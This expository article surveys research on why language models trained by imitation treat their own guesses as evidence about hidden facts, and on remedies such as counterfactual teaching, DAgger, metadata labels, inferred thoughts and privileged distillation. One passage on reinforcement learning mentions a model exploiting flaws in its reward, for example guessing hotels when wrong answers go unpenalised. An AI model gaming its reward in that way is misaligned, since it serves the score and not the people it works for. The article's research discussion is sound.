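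The proof works by counting. For each recording i, the learner counts how often each action led to each result, which gives a response rate $\hat p_i$, and how often the expert chose each action, which gives a policy $\hat\pi_i$. It doesn't need to know what the hidden context was, because each recording stands for one possible context. When the learner acts, it weights the recordings by how well their response rates explain its own results:

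$$w_i \propto \prod_t \hat p_i(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

It then follows the weighted average of the policies $\hat\pi_i$. Suppose it pulls arm 3 of the bandit and wins nothing. In a fifth of the recordings, arm 3 pays out 75% of the time, so these recordings get a weight of 0.25, and the rest get 0.75. The probability that arm 3 is best falls to 1/13, which is correct when the pull is treated as an intervention.

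The food stand shows why long recordings help so much. Suppose that each recording covers 500 customers at one stand instead of a single conversation. With the same rates of mistakes and objections as before, a typical log from a taco stand would contain:

| The employee says | Conversations | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| "Tacos" | 490 | 49 |
| "Cheeseburgers" | 10 | 9 |

At this stand, saying "cheeseburgers" draws an objection 90% of the time. At a cheeseburger stand, it would draw one 10% of the time. A model that says "cheeseburgers" at an unfamiliar stand should therefore predict a 50% chance of an objection, which is correct. Separate transcripts of the same conversations gave an estimate of 11.6% because they didn't show which conversations came from the same stand.

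The ten mistakes are essential because the expert in the prize-or-frog problem never opens the wrong box, so no recording of the expert shows what happens to someone who does.

Vuorio and colleagues also outline a practical version that uses only recordings. It learns a simulator of the environment from the recordings and trains the inference network on simulated attempts, in which the actions don't depend on the context. They warn that this is a harder learning problem. At the food stand, for example, the recordings would contain only a handful of wrong answers, and the simulator would have to learn from these how customers react to mistakes.

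### Why documents do not fit the theorem

The bandit has only ten state-action combinations, and the expert pulls each of the worse arms about 10% of the time. In a document, the state gets longer with every token, so no state occurs twice.

A more basic problem is that a document by a single writer contains no responses. Once the writer has chosen a word, the next state is the old text plus that word, whatever the writer knew. The results therefore have the same probability in every context, and a model that treats all its own words as interventions never learns anything about θ:

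$$P(\theta \mid do(x_1, \dots, x_n)) = P(\theta)$$

A model that writes an obituary without help gains no evidence about the person who died, however long the obituary gets. Conversations are more promising because the other person's replies are real responses to what the model writes, so they can provide evidence about the hidden context.

In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study a learner that can see the context when it acts but learns from recordings that omit it. They prove that if the context doesn't affect how the environment responds, and may be distributed differently in the recordings than when the learner acts, the recordings can't in general identify the right policy. Imitation may even produce the worst possible one.

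Suppose a log contains only the employees' answers, of which 70% are "cheeseburgers" and 30% are "tacos". Perhaps employees name the dish they sell, and 70% of stands sell cheeseburgers. Or perhaps they name the dish they don't sell, and 30% of stands sell cheeseburgers. Both explanations fit the log perfectly, so the log doesn't determine which dish a learner should name, even if the learner can read the menu. A language model would reject the second explanation, but only because other documents show that employees normally name what they sell.

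### Labels that identify the source

A transcript seldom shows whether the speaker was guessing, but a label could add that information. A model trained on the earlier mix of 90 informed employees and 10 who guess learns a single figure for how often "cheeseburgers" is right, which is 93.2%. If a label showed whether each employee could see the menu, the model would instead learn a figure of 98% for those who could and 50% for those who couldn't.

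The developer could then put "cannot see the menu" in the model's prompt. The model would still condition on every word, but it would correctly give its own guess a 50% probability because the label would specify what kind of speaker to predict.

The labels that researchers have tested are less specific. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each training document. The model didn't have to predict the label itself. For the last 10% of training, they removed the labels so that the model would also work without them. They compared versions of a model with 1.6 billion parameters on ten tasks, none of which supplied a label:

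| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No labels, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 |
| No labels, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 |
| Labels until the last 10%, 160 billion tokens | 56.7 |
| Labels throughout, 160 billion tokens | 50.3 |

Adding labels reduced the amount of training data needed by a third, but a model that had always seen labels did badly without them. The labels also didn't improve the prediction of unlabelled text, where the model was very slightly worse than one trained on the same amount of data without labels.

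*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a similar saving from web addresses: training with them on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion. Labels for a document's quality, topic or format gave no noticeable speed-up. Gao and colleagues, however, got nearly the full benefit from short topic descriptions that another model wrote for each document.

Replacing each website's name with a random string worked just as well. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents together. Grouping also made the 500-customer log useful, so such labels could in principle reduce confounding. If a label identified a single food stand, the model could learn what that stand sells, and its own guess would no longer affect its belief about the menu. But a label such as en.wikipedia.org covers many articles whose writers knew different things.

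A label can also make matters worse. Adding the name of a real trivia website to the prompt raised the model's score on a test of common knowledge from 54.7% to 60.9%. The label makes the model predict what a better-informed writer would say, which helps with facts it has stored. But if the model has to guess a birth year, the same label should make it treat the guess as more reliable.

### When the label is missing at use

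Without a label, a model has to estimate the source j from the text so far, t, and average over the possibilities:

$$P(w \mid t) = \sum_j P(w \mid t, j)\,P(j \mid t)$$

If the model wrote part of t, the last factor uses the model's own words as evidence about the source. Removing the labels at the end of training restores the model's general performance but doesn't change this.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, use the same decomposition to explain why labels sometimes do harm. They generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five two-way choices of rules. Half the training strings had labels that revealed some or all of these choices, and the other half had blank labels. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled string and measured how often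 it completed the string grammatically:

| Choices revealed by the labels | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Models trained with detailed labels nearly always failed on the shortest prompts. Predictions of the grammar from their internal states after five symbols were also no better than chance. These models had learned to use the label when it was available and were worse at inferring the grammar without it. On longer prompts, they did about as well as the other models or better.

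All the models had almost the same average prediction loss on unlabelled strings, so the usual measure of pre-training would not have detected the problem. Labels lowered the loss only when the model also had them during the test.

The grammar in this experiment resembles a writer's intention, which a model is right to infer from any text, including its own. Detailed labels weakened the models' ability to make this useful inference in short texts, but they regained it in longer ones. A language model that regained this ability could also draw false conclusions about facts from its own words.

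### Phrasebooks and customer files

A developer can add the missing information itself during training, instead of a label. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) did this with an artificial translation task in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*. Each translation took five steps, and each step used a phrasebook that replaced pairs of characters with other pairs. The model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, had to give the final translation without writing out the steps. It had already learned to use such phrasebooks from examples with different entries.

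During training, the prompt contained the relevant phrasebook entries, except for some that the researchers removed at random, and the loss covered only the answer. Removing 20% of the entries was enough for the model to translate perfectly without a phrasebook by the end of training. The model stored only the entries whose removal had increased its loss. The best schedule removed more and more entries as training went on, and needed about a tenth as many examples as ordinary fine-tuning. Training failed if the entries were wrong, if the researchers never removed any, or if the model had not first learned to use phrasebooks.

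This removes the hidden context, because every example relies on the same phrasebook and the model can memorize it. The same is true of a software manual that thousands of forum answers rely on. But memorizing one customer's file doesn't supply the hidden context for the next customer, who has a different file.

In Leo Gao's argument, a travel agent asks which hotel a customer means only in the 5% of cases where she has no file. Suppose a developer adds each file to its transcript and leaves the space empty when the agent had no file. The model then learns to ask whenever the space is empty, which is what it should do.

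Suppose the developer also removes 20% of the files at random, as with the phrasebook entries. Of every 100 transcripts, 5 never had a file and 19 had theirs removed, so the space is empty in 24. The agent asked a question in 5 of those 24. When the space is empty, the model will therefore ask a question 21% of the time and book a hotel at random otherwise. Although removing context during training encourages a model to memorize facts that stay the same from case to case, it also teaches the model to guess facts that vary.

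### Inferring the writer's unwritten thoughts

Often nobody recorded what the writer knew. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tried to reconstruct it from the text. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a passage and the text before it, and told it to write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to the passage. They added these inferences to 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages and further trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the result.

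In about half of the training examples, the thought came before the passage, which taught the model to think before writing. In the rest it came afterwards, which taught the model to infer thoughts from text. The scores on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, were:

| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
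| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The total amount of training was about the same in each case. The last model's MATH score fell to 20.3% when it had to reason in ordinary text instead of in a marked section for thoughts.

Some of this gain may have come from GPT-4o-mini's greater ability. In another experiment, the small model learned from a limited number of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts and then produced its own. It wrote four candidate thoughts Z for each passage X and picked one at random, with probabilities proportional to

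$$\frac{p(Z, X)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

The numerator is larger for thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the passage likely. The denominator is the probability that the model writes that thought after seeing the passage, and dividing by it corrects for how often the model proposes the thought. Repeating the process improved the MATH score for three rounds, and the model did better than one trained on the original pages with the same amount of computation.

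Adding inferred thoughts to the training data can reduce the confounding when the hidden context is work that the writer did off the page. If a web page gives some figures and says "The total comes to 7,429", an inferred thought can supply the missing calculation. A model that has learned to write such thoughts will add up the figures before it states a total, so the total is based on a calculation in the model's own context.

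It can't do the same for the taste of a restaurant's soup. If a review says "delicious", GPT-4o-mini might add the thought that the stock was rich, but it has no information about the soup beyond the review and whatever it learned from other documents. When the small model later writes a review, it will start by making up a similar thought. Even with perfect training, the reviews come out as they would have without the thoughts:

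$$\sum_Z p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z) = p(X)$$

Gao's imitator only behaves as if it had made up the missing file, while a model that writes such thoughts actually makes up the missing information first. Ruan and colleagues tested their method mostly on mathematical text. They hope to extend it to general text, where much more of the hidden context is like the taste of the soup.

### Pairs of independent answers

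Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to detect that information is missing, not to recover it. Each training example contains a question $x$ and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, that experts gave independently. The model predicts the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. A student who knows the material gains nothing by copying from a neighbour. Similarly, if the first answer helps the model predict the second, the experts must have known something that the model didn't.

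To test an answer y of its own, the model calculates its probability twice, once normally and once as if an expert had just given the same answer. The result is an estimate of how far the model's probability is from the experts':

$$V(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\big[\,p(y_2 = y \mid y_1 = y, x) - p(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Suppose that a model knows one coin to be fair. Another coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability, and the model can't tell which. It predicts heads with a probability of 50% for both. After one toss lands heads, the prediction for the fair coin stays at 50%, so V is zero. For the biased coin, it rises to

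$$\frac{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.82$$

V is then 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. Its square root, 0.4, is the distance between the prediction of 50% and the coin's true rate of 90% or 10%.

Johnson and colleagues also define a confidence score:

$$C(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_2 = y \mid y_1 = y, x)}$$

They prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are well calibrated, the proportion of its answers that no expert would have given is at most the average of 1 − C. Suppose two travel agents answer each customer separately, and each has a 5% chance of not finding the customer's file and having to ask which hotel the customer means. The model gives any particular hotel a probability of 9.5%, which rises to 95% if the other agent has booked it, so C is 0.1. A random booking is wrong 90% of the time, which equals 1 − C. Asking has a probability of 5% whether or not the other agent asked,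 so its C is 1. A program that accepts only answers with C close to 1 will therefore always ask.

This test deliberately treats the model's guess as an expert's answer, which is the mistake that causes self-delusion. The more the guess changes the prediction, the less the guess should be trusted.

In one experiment, a small model learned to make true statements about the digits of π. For the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, "That's spelled S E V E N" got a confidence score of 0.09 and "That's an even number" got 0.53, both close to the chance that such a statement is true of a random digit. Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally slightly below the limit. Filtering by confidence let the model give more answers with fewer errors than other common filters did. However, calibration was imperfect, and some scores were above 1, which should be impossible.

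Another experiment came closer to confounded imitation. Experts crossed a frozen lake and always avoided an unsafe patch, but the model's input included the patch's position only half the time. Each training pair showed two routes from experts who faced the same patch. When the position was missing, the confidence test rejected every route across the ice and kept only those around the lake, so the program stayed safe without learning where the patch was.

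Web text rarely contains suitable pairs of answers, because the two must come from people who had the same hidden information and didn't influence each other. On a forum, people usually read the earlier replies before adding their own, and newspapers often reprint the same agency report. If one answer is a copy of the other, seeing the first always helps the model predict the second, so the model appears to lack knowledge even when it doesn't.

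Pairs written by people with different information cause a more serious error. Suppose two unrelated writers complete the sentence "My grandmother was born in". One grandmother's birth year doesn't help predict the other's, so C is 1 for every year, and a made-up year passes the test. A useful pair would have to come from two relatives writing independently about the same woman.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that pairs may not be available for every dataset and suggest collecting them for fine-tuning. At a food stand, collecting a pair would mean asking two employees the same question without letting either hear the other's answer.

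## Does training a model on its own outputs remove the problem?

Training a model on its own outputs can remove self-delusion if something outside the model responds to those outputs and the response depends on the hidden facts. Examples are a customer who objects to "cheeseburgers" and a padlock that stays shut. Without such a response, the model only relearns its own habits. A model that learns to stop treating its guesses as evidence can still state them too confidently.

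### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues call their training method *counterfactual teaching*. It needs an expert who can see the hidden context and comment on what the model does. A practice session goes as follows:

1. The trainer draws a hidden context at random and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model gives each possible action a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities.
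3. The expert reveals what it would have done at that point. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's answer.
4. The trainer discards the expert's answer. The model's own action goes into the history, and the environment responds to it.
5. A second, ordinary loss scores how well the model predicted that response. The next round then starts from step 2.

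The method is "counterfactual" because its loss concerns an action that nobody took. The loss penalizes the model only for giving a low probability to what the expert would have done, not for what the model did.

The food stand example shows why this works. Take 100 practice conversations in which the model says "cheeseburgers" without seeing the menu. Because its choice doesn't depend on the menu, 50 take place at cheeseburger stands and 50 at taco stands. Customers object in 5 of the cheeseburger conversations and 45 of the taco ones. An employee listening in, who names the right dish 98% of the time, would now say "cheeseburgers" in about 6 of the 50 conversations with objections. The loss is smallest when the model gives that answer a probability of about 12%, which is the interventional policy. A model trained on recordings gives it about 83%.

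Ortega and colleagues prove the general result for a model flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss. With P for the model's probabilities and Q for the true ones,

$$P(a_t \mid a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}) = Q(a_t \mid do(a_1), o_1, \dots, do(a_{t-1}), o_{t-1})$$

The left-hand side contains no *do* because the network only reads a list of past events. The practice sessions make the two sides equal because the model itself took every past action in them.

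The method takes a lot of labor, because an informed employee has to follow every practice conversation. It also does not change the model's first guess. Employees always name a dish, so the model learns to name one too, and it is wrong half the time.

### DAgger and compounding errors

Robotics researchers already had a method that looks much the same. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger ("dataset aggregation") in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as cloning with a loop added. The learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the learner should have taken, and the learner retrains on the old and new examples together. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tried it on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting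 recognition.

They designed DAgger to correct compounding errors by supplying examples in states that the expert never reached. More recordings can also solve that problem. In the setting that Foster and colleagues studied, the expert is one of a finite set Π of policies that the learner can represent. With n recordings, cloning then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D_H^2(\text{learner}, \text{expert}) \leq \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

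The left-hand side measures how much the learner's complete sequences differ from the expert's. The right-hand side shrinks as n grows and doesn't include the number of steps. But the theorem doesn't cover a driver who has heard the forecast, because Π contains only policies that the learner could follow without hearing it.

Ortega and colleagues make the same distinction. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the expert, but the bias from hidden context remains however good the predictions are. The student therefore needs the expert's answers during practice when there is hidden context.

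DAgger's pooled data still include the original recordings, in which the expert chose the earlier actions, and this matters more under confounding than it does for drift. Suppose a model trains on 100 recorded conversations that open with "cheeseburgers" and on 100 practice ones. Of the 61.6 that contain an objection, 14.8 come from cheeseburger stands, so the model learns a 24% probability that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The correct figure is 84% for the recordings and 10% for practice. More rounds of practice bring the pooled figure closer to 10% but never fully remove the influence of the recordings.

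### Marking the model's own words

A model could keep the two figures apart if it had two versions of the word "cheeseburgers", one for employees and one for itself. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol x and its intervened version do(x) as different symbols. The model then has to learn what follows x from recordings and what follows do(x) from practice.

Chat software already puts a marker before each turn to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking, so "cheeseburgers" in the assistant's turn looks different from "cheeseburgers" on a web page. But the model learns what the marker means from training, and in supervised fine-tuning, people or stronger models write the assistant's turns, often with information that the model lacks. The marker then identifies a role, and whoever played that role in the training data may well have known the answer.

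In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a training set of this kind. They simulated users, each with a hidden record of goals, beliefs and moods, and had an "Oracle" assistant read the record before writing each reply. A student model learned to write the same replies from the conversation alone. Like any model that imitates a better-informed expert, the student can at best average over the hidden records that fit the conversation.

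Each reply also becomes part of the history for the next one, so the Oracle wrote all the earlier assistant turns in the student's training examples. Suppose the Oracle knows that a user has just lost a parent, and suggests a quiet holiday. In the training data, that suggestion is good evidence of the loss. When the student happens to suggest a quiet holiday, its words follow the same marker as the Oracle's, and its later replies may become sympathetic for no reason.

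The training improved the student. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 23.4% to 56.8% on a test of following preferences a user had revealed earlier. The benchmarks covered memory, preferences and reasoning about beliefs, so they don't show how the student treats its own earlier guesses.

Training a model on its own turns can teach it the right meaning of the assistant marker. If the model talks to real customers and learns from their replies, the marker comes before its own guesses, which are right half the time. The model can learn how reliable these guesses are without changing how it interprets a web page. Role markers make this correction possible, but only training on the model's own turns teaches it.

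### Sharp transitions in a bandit

Swamy and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy learners in a version of the five-armed bandit. Each pull produces a sometimes incorrect signal of whether the arm was the right one, and the learner never sees its reward. They varied how often the expert and the signal were right, let each learner make 2,000 pulls, and averaged over 100 trials.

The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings and failed badly in others, and a slight change to either setting could switch it from one result to the other. Where it failed, it kept repeating the arm it picked first, so it was right in about one trial in five, even after 2,000 pulls of evidence against that arm.

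The earlier rule that a false belief lasts when the expert's choices are stronger evidence than the feedback shows where the trouble should start:

| How often the signal is right | A false belief can last if the expert is right more often than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 27% |
| 75% | 43% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 96% |

With a signal that is right 90% of the time, cloning is safe if the expert is right 65% of the time but not if the expert is right 75% of the time. This fits another finding by Swamy and colleagues, that the off-policy learner handled a wider range of signals when the expert made more mistakes.

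### Errors that fade and errors that add up

Swamy and colleagues also proved limits on how far each kind of learner can fall short of the expert. Let gap(T) be the difference between the expert's and the learner's average reward per step over T steps. In the long run,

$$\text{on-policy: } \lim_{T\to\infty} \text{gap}(T) \leq H\,\varepsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$$

$$\text{off-policy: } \lim_{T\to\infty} \text{gap}(T) \leq \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big[\varepsilon_{\text{off}}(t) + \delta_{\text{off}}(t)\big]$$

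Here $\varepsilon_{\text{on}}(t)$ is the learner's error at step t in matching the expert on histories the learner produced, and $\varepsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the error that remains as t goes to infinity. H is an upper bound on how much performance the expert loses in recovering from any single mistake. The off-policy error $\varepsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$ is the same error measured on the expert's histories, and $\delta_{\text{off}}(t)$ measures how much of the context cannot yet be inferred from the history.

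The on-policy limit depends only on the errors that remain in the end, while the off-policy limit adds up every error from the start. Suppose the error is 0.5 at the first step and halves at each step after that. The error shrinks to zero, so an on-policy learner eventually does as well as the expert. But the errors add up to 1, so the off-policy limit allows an average loss of one point per step forever, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems the off-policy learner does this badly.

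A third limit applies to methods that practise in the environment and compare their attempts with the expert's recordings. It also depends only on the remaining error, so a learner that can practise doesn't always need a live expert. All these guarantees of success assume that the history eventually reveals the context, as a bandit's signals do.

The researchers then tried two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known to the expert. One learner could see only whether it was above or below the target, and the other found out the target at step 200. The cloned policies performed worse on average when given the last five steps of history. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions better with history than without.

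Self-delusion would produce these results, since the history contains the learner's own actions. But the results don't isolate its effect, because a cloned policy that drifts into unfamiliar states also has an unfamiliar history, and DAgger corrects both self-delusion and this unfamiliarity.

### A padlock with five unknown switches

Douglas and colleagues removed a delusion without consulting an expert. They used a padlock with 15 switches that opens when all the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code never change, and the last five are different in every game. The experts in the training data always knew the whole code, so they flipped only the switches that were wrong and opened the lock.

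A small network trained on these games can learn the first ten digits but has to guess the rest. After flipping some of the last five switches, it predicts that the lock will open, because it always did when an expert had flipped them. The researchers measured how far this prediction was from the true probability. They then fine-tuned the network on its own games, each labelled as a success or a failure:

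| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | – | 0.05% |

The measure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. It is 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, when a player is certain that the lock will open but the real chance is one in four.

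Fine-tuning made the network much better at predicting whether it had succeeded but barely better at succeeding. The small gain in success isn't surprising, because a player who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the other five once passes through only six of the 32 possible settings of those five, or 19%. To do much better, the network would have to start flipping switches back, which the experts never needed to do.

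The correction works because the model's guesses are independent of the code. The model can therefore learn directly from its own games what the back-door formula would calculate, without anyone recording the code or drawing a causal diagram. Douglas and colleagues point out that the trainer only needs to set the hidden fact independently of the model's action and let the model see the real outcome. Their proof mainly covers the case of a single hidden fact and a single action.

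### Retraining on winning games

The same paper shows that retraining can also cure predictor-policy incoherence, the error in which a model picks its first move as if a weaker player would make the later ones. In the three-card game, where three diamonds always win, the trainer keeps only the games that the model won, retrains it on those, and repeats. Working this through from random play gives:

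| Rounds of retraining | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% |

The first round of training produces the mistake described earlier, but it also makes opening with a diamond a certain win. Each further round therefore makes that opening more common.

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process always ends in an optimal policy if the game has a fixed number of steps, the player either wins or loses at the end, and the starting policy gives every move some probability. They define a policy's incoherence as the distance between the policy and the moves it makes in the games it wins, added up over all states:

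$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_s D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, \text{win}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Incoherence falls to zero in the limit, but the theorem doesn't promise that it falls at every round. In an experiment with noughts and crosses, it didn't. A small model learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played to win against an opponent who moved at random. The researchers retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scored 1 and a draw scored 0.5:

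| | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, moving first | Incoherence, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose even in games where the model moved second, although it had moved first in every game used for retraining. Incoherence fell and then rose again. The experiment therefore supports the claim that retraining improves play, but does not show whether greater coherence was the reason.

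### Reinforcement learning and the choice of reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model is in much the same position as the padlock player. It writes the words without knowing the hidden facts and is then scored on the result. Suppose a model at the food stand earns a point whenever it ends up naming the right dish. After an objection, sticking to "cheeseburgers" is right 10% of the time and switching to tacos is right 90% of the time. Switching therefore earns more points on average, whatever a human employee would have done. Douglas and colleagues expect both of the faults they describe to fade with this kind of training, but they tested only small games.

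A reward can also teach a model to ask questions, which counterfactual teaching can't. In Leo Gao's example, a travel agent had customers' files and asked which hotel they meant only 5% of the time, so a model trained to imitate the agent asks just as rarely. Suppose the model instead gets 1 point for the right hotel, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for asking. A guess among ten hotels scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so a model that maximizes its score always asks.

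This was Gao's argument for reinforcement learning, but Gao also cautioned that a reward that fully captures what people want is hard to write, and that a model may exploit its flaws in ways that are harder to foresee than the errors of cloning. If the reward didn't penalize choosing the wrong hotel, the model would never ask, just as benchmarks that don't penalize wrong answers encourage guessing. Basing the reward on a satisfaction survey at the end of the call would have a similar effect, because customers wouldn't yet know about the wrong hotel.

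Developers often limit such exploitation with a penalty on the distance between the trained model and the original clone. If the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence with weight β, the best policy for an average reward R(a) is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

In the hotel example, this model asks 10% of the time when β is 1 and 74% of the time when β is 0.2. The penalty limits the good change as well as the bad ones. A model that always asks is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0, from the clone, while one that always books the same hotel is ln(1/0.095), or 2.4, from it. Gao doubted that adjusting β would be enough, and suggested looking for a penalty that is small for correcting a model's confidence and large for changing anything else.

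No penalty helps if the reward doesn't depend on the hidden fact. For example, a grader who doesn't know when somebody's grandmother was born will give the answers 1931 and 1932 the same score.

### Teachers that read the student's text

In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer, a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each next token, and the student learns to match them. This has the form of counterfactual teaching, with a second model in place of the expert.

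But the teacher usually gets only the context that the student gets. If the student writes "It's cheeseburgers", the teacher predicts the next words from a context with that sentence in the assistant's turn. If the teacher treats the sentence as if its writer knew the fact, the student will learn to do the same, because it is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. On-policy distillation can therefore remove self-delusion only if the teacher is free of it or has access to the hidden fact.

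Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, show that the method has a different advantage. Their expert has no extra information but makes random errors, following a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and a corrupt one otherwise. The learner wants to match the good policy. Leaving out constants, the number of sequences it needs to get within ε of that policy is

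$$\text{recordings: } \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)^{H+2}} \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: } \frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2}$$

where H is now the number of steps. With errors at 5% of steps and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the formula for recordings contains a factor of about 10²², and the on-policy formula a factor of about a million.

The test task was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with each step written out. In a new variant of on-policy distillation, the student writes its most likely token at each step during practice instead of sampling. When the teacher made errors 20% of the time, this variant learned the task perfectly, while cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from over a million interactions. With an error-free teacher, cloning learned fastest.

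This helps explain why on-policy distillation often beats fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, but it has little bearing on confounding. An expert's random mistakes contain no information about a hidden fact, and the problem in the food stand example came from an employee who was nearly always right.

### Teachers that know the answer

Other methods do give the teacher hidden information. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, used one model as both teacher and student, and put a hint in the teacher's prompt. The hint came from a stronger model's successful attempt at the same task, such as the list of database look-ups it had made. In one method, the student acts and earns a reward, minus a penalty for departing from what the hinted teacher would have written:

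$$J = E_{\text{student}}[R] - \beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s, \text{hint})\big)$$

In the other, the teacher acts and the student learns from its attempts. These are the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on travel planning and simulated customer service:

| Training | Travel planning | Shop customers | Airline customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
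| Student acts, hinted teacher corrects | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| Hinted teacher acts, student learns | 40.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |

The model didn't train on airline tasks, and scores there varied too much between runs to rank the last two methods. On the other tasks, learning from the teacher's attempts worked better, although the theory of self-delusion suggests that letting the student act should work better. This is probably because little stayed hidden from the student, which could make the look-ups listed in the hint and get the same information from the database.

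Some of the hidden context leaked through. The student and teacher disagreed most strongly on a few tokens that referred to the hint, including the word "hint" itself, even though the student had no hint to refer to. Penaloza and colleagues added a penalty for such words, but it hardly changed the results. A student that learned from the teacher's attempts generally did worse the more the hint had changed the teacher's behaviour.

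A hint has more serious effects when the student can't look it up. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 hard mathematics problems, with different amounts of help. They counted ten words that usually express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check":

| What the model received | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt |
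|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. When the model had written those answers without help, its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, barely changed, going from 55% to 51%. When it had written them with the full solution in view, its score fell to 20%. Both sets contained only correct answers, but the second taught the model to write as if it already had the solution.

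The student's AIME performance still fell by about 40% when it wrote its own answers and a teacher with the full solution corrected each token. This is the limit of counterfactual teaching suggested by the food stand example. The student no longer treats its own words as an expert's, but it still learns what an informed expert would write next, and someone who has the solution has little reason to write "wait". The same method quickly improved chemistry scores. Kim and colleagues think that confident answers do less harm when the training tasks are few and the test tasks resemble them.

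Removing doubt from training text can do harm even when nobody has the solution. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes models that were told to express no uncertainty and then trained on 800 of their own correct answers written that way. They became less likely to correct their own mistakes. A hidden solution is therefore one of several causes of overconfident training text.

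### Doubt after reinforcement learning

Kim and colleagues' comparison method offers some evidence on Gao's hope that rewards would correct a model's confidence. It was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. It had no informed teacher, and its effect on words of doubt depended on the starting point:

- The 7-billion-parameter model already expressed a lot of doubt. It came to express slightly more, and its AIME score rose from 54.7% to 56.0%.
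- An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in its reasoning mode expressed even more. GRPO reduced this, and scores on new problems stayed about the same.
- The same Qwen model with reasoning turned off expressed little doubt at first. GRPO quickly increased it, and training scores rose sharply.

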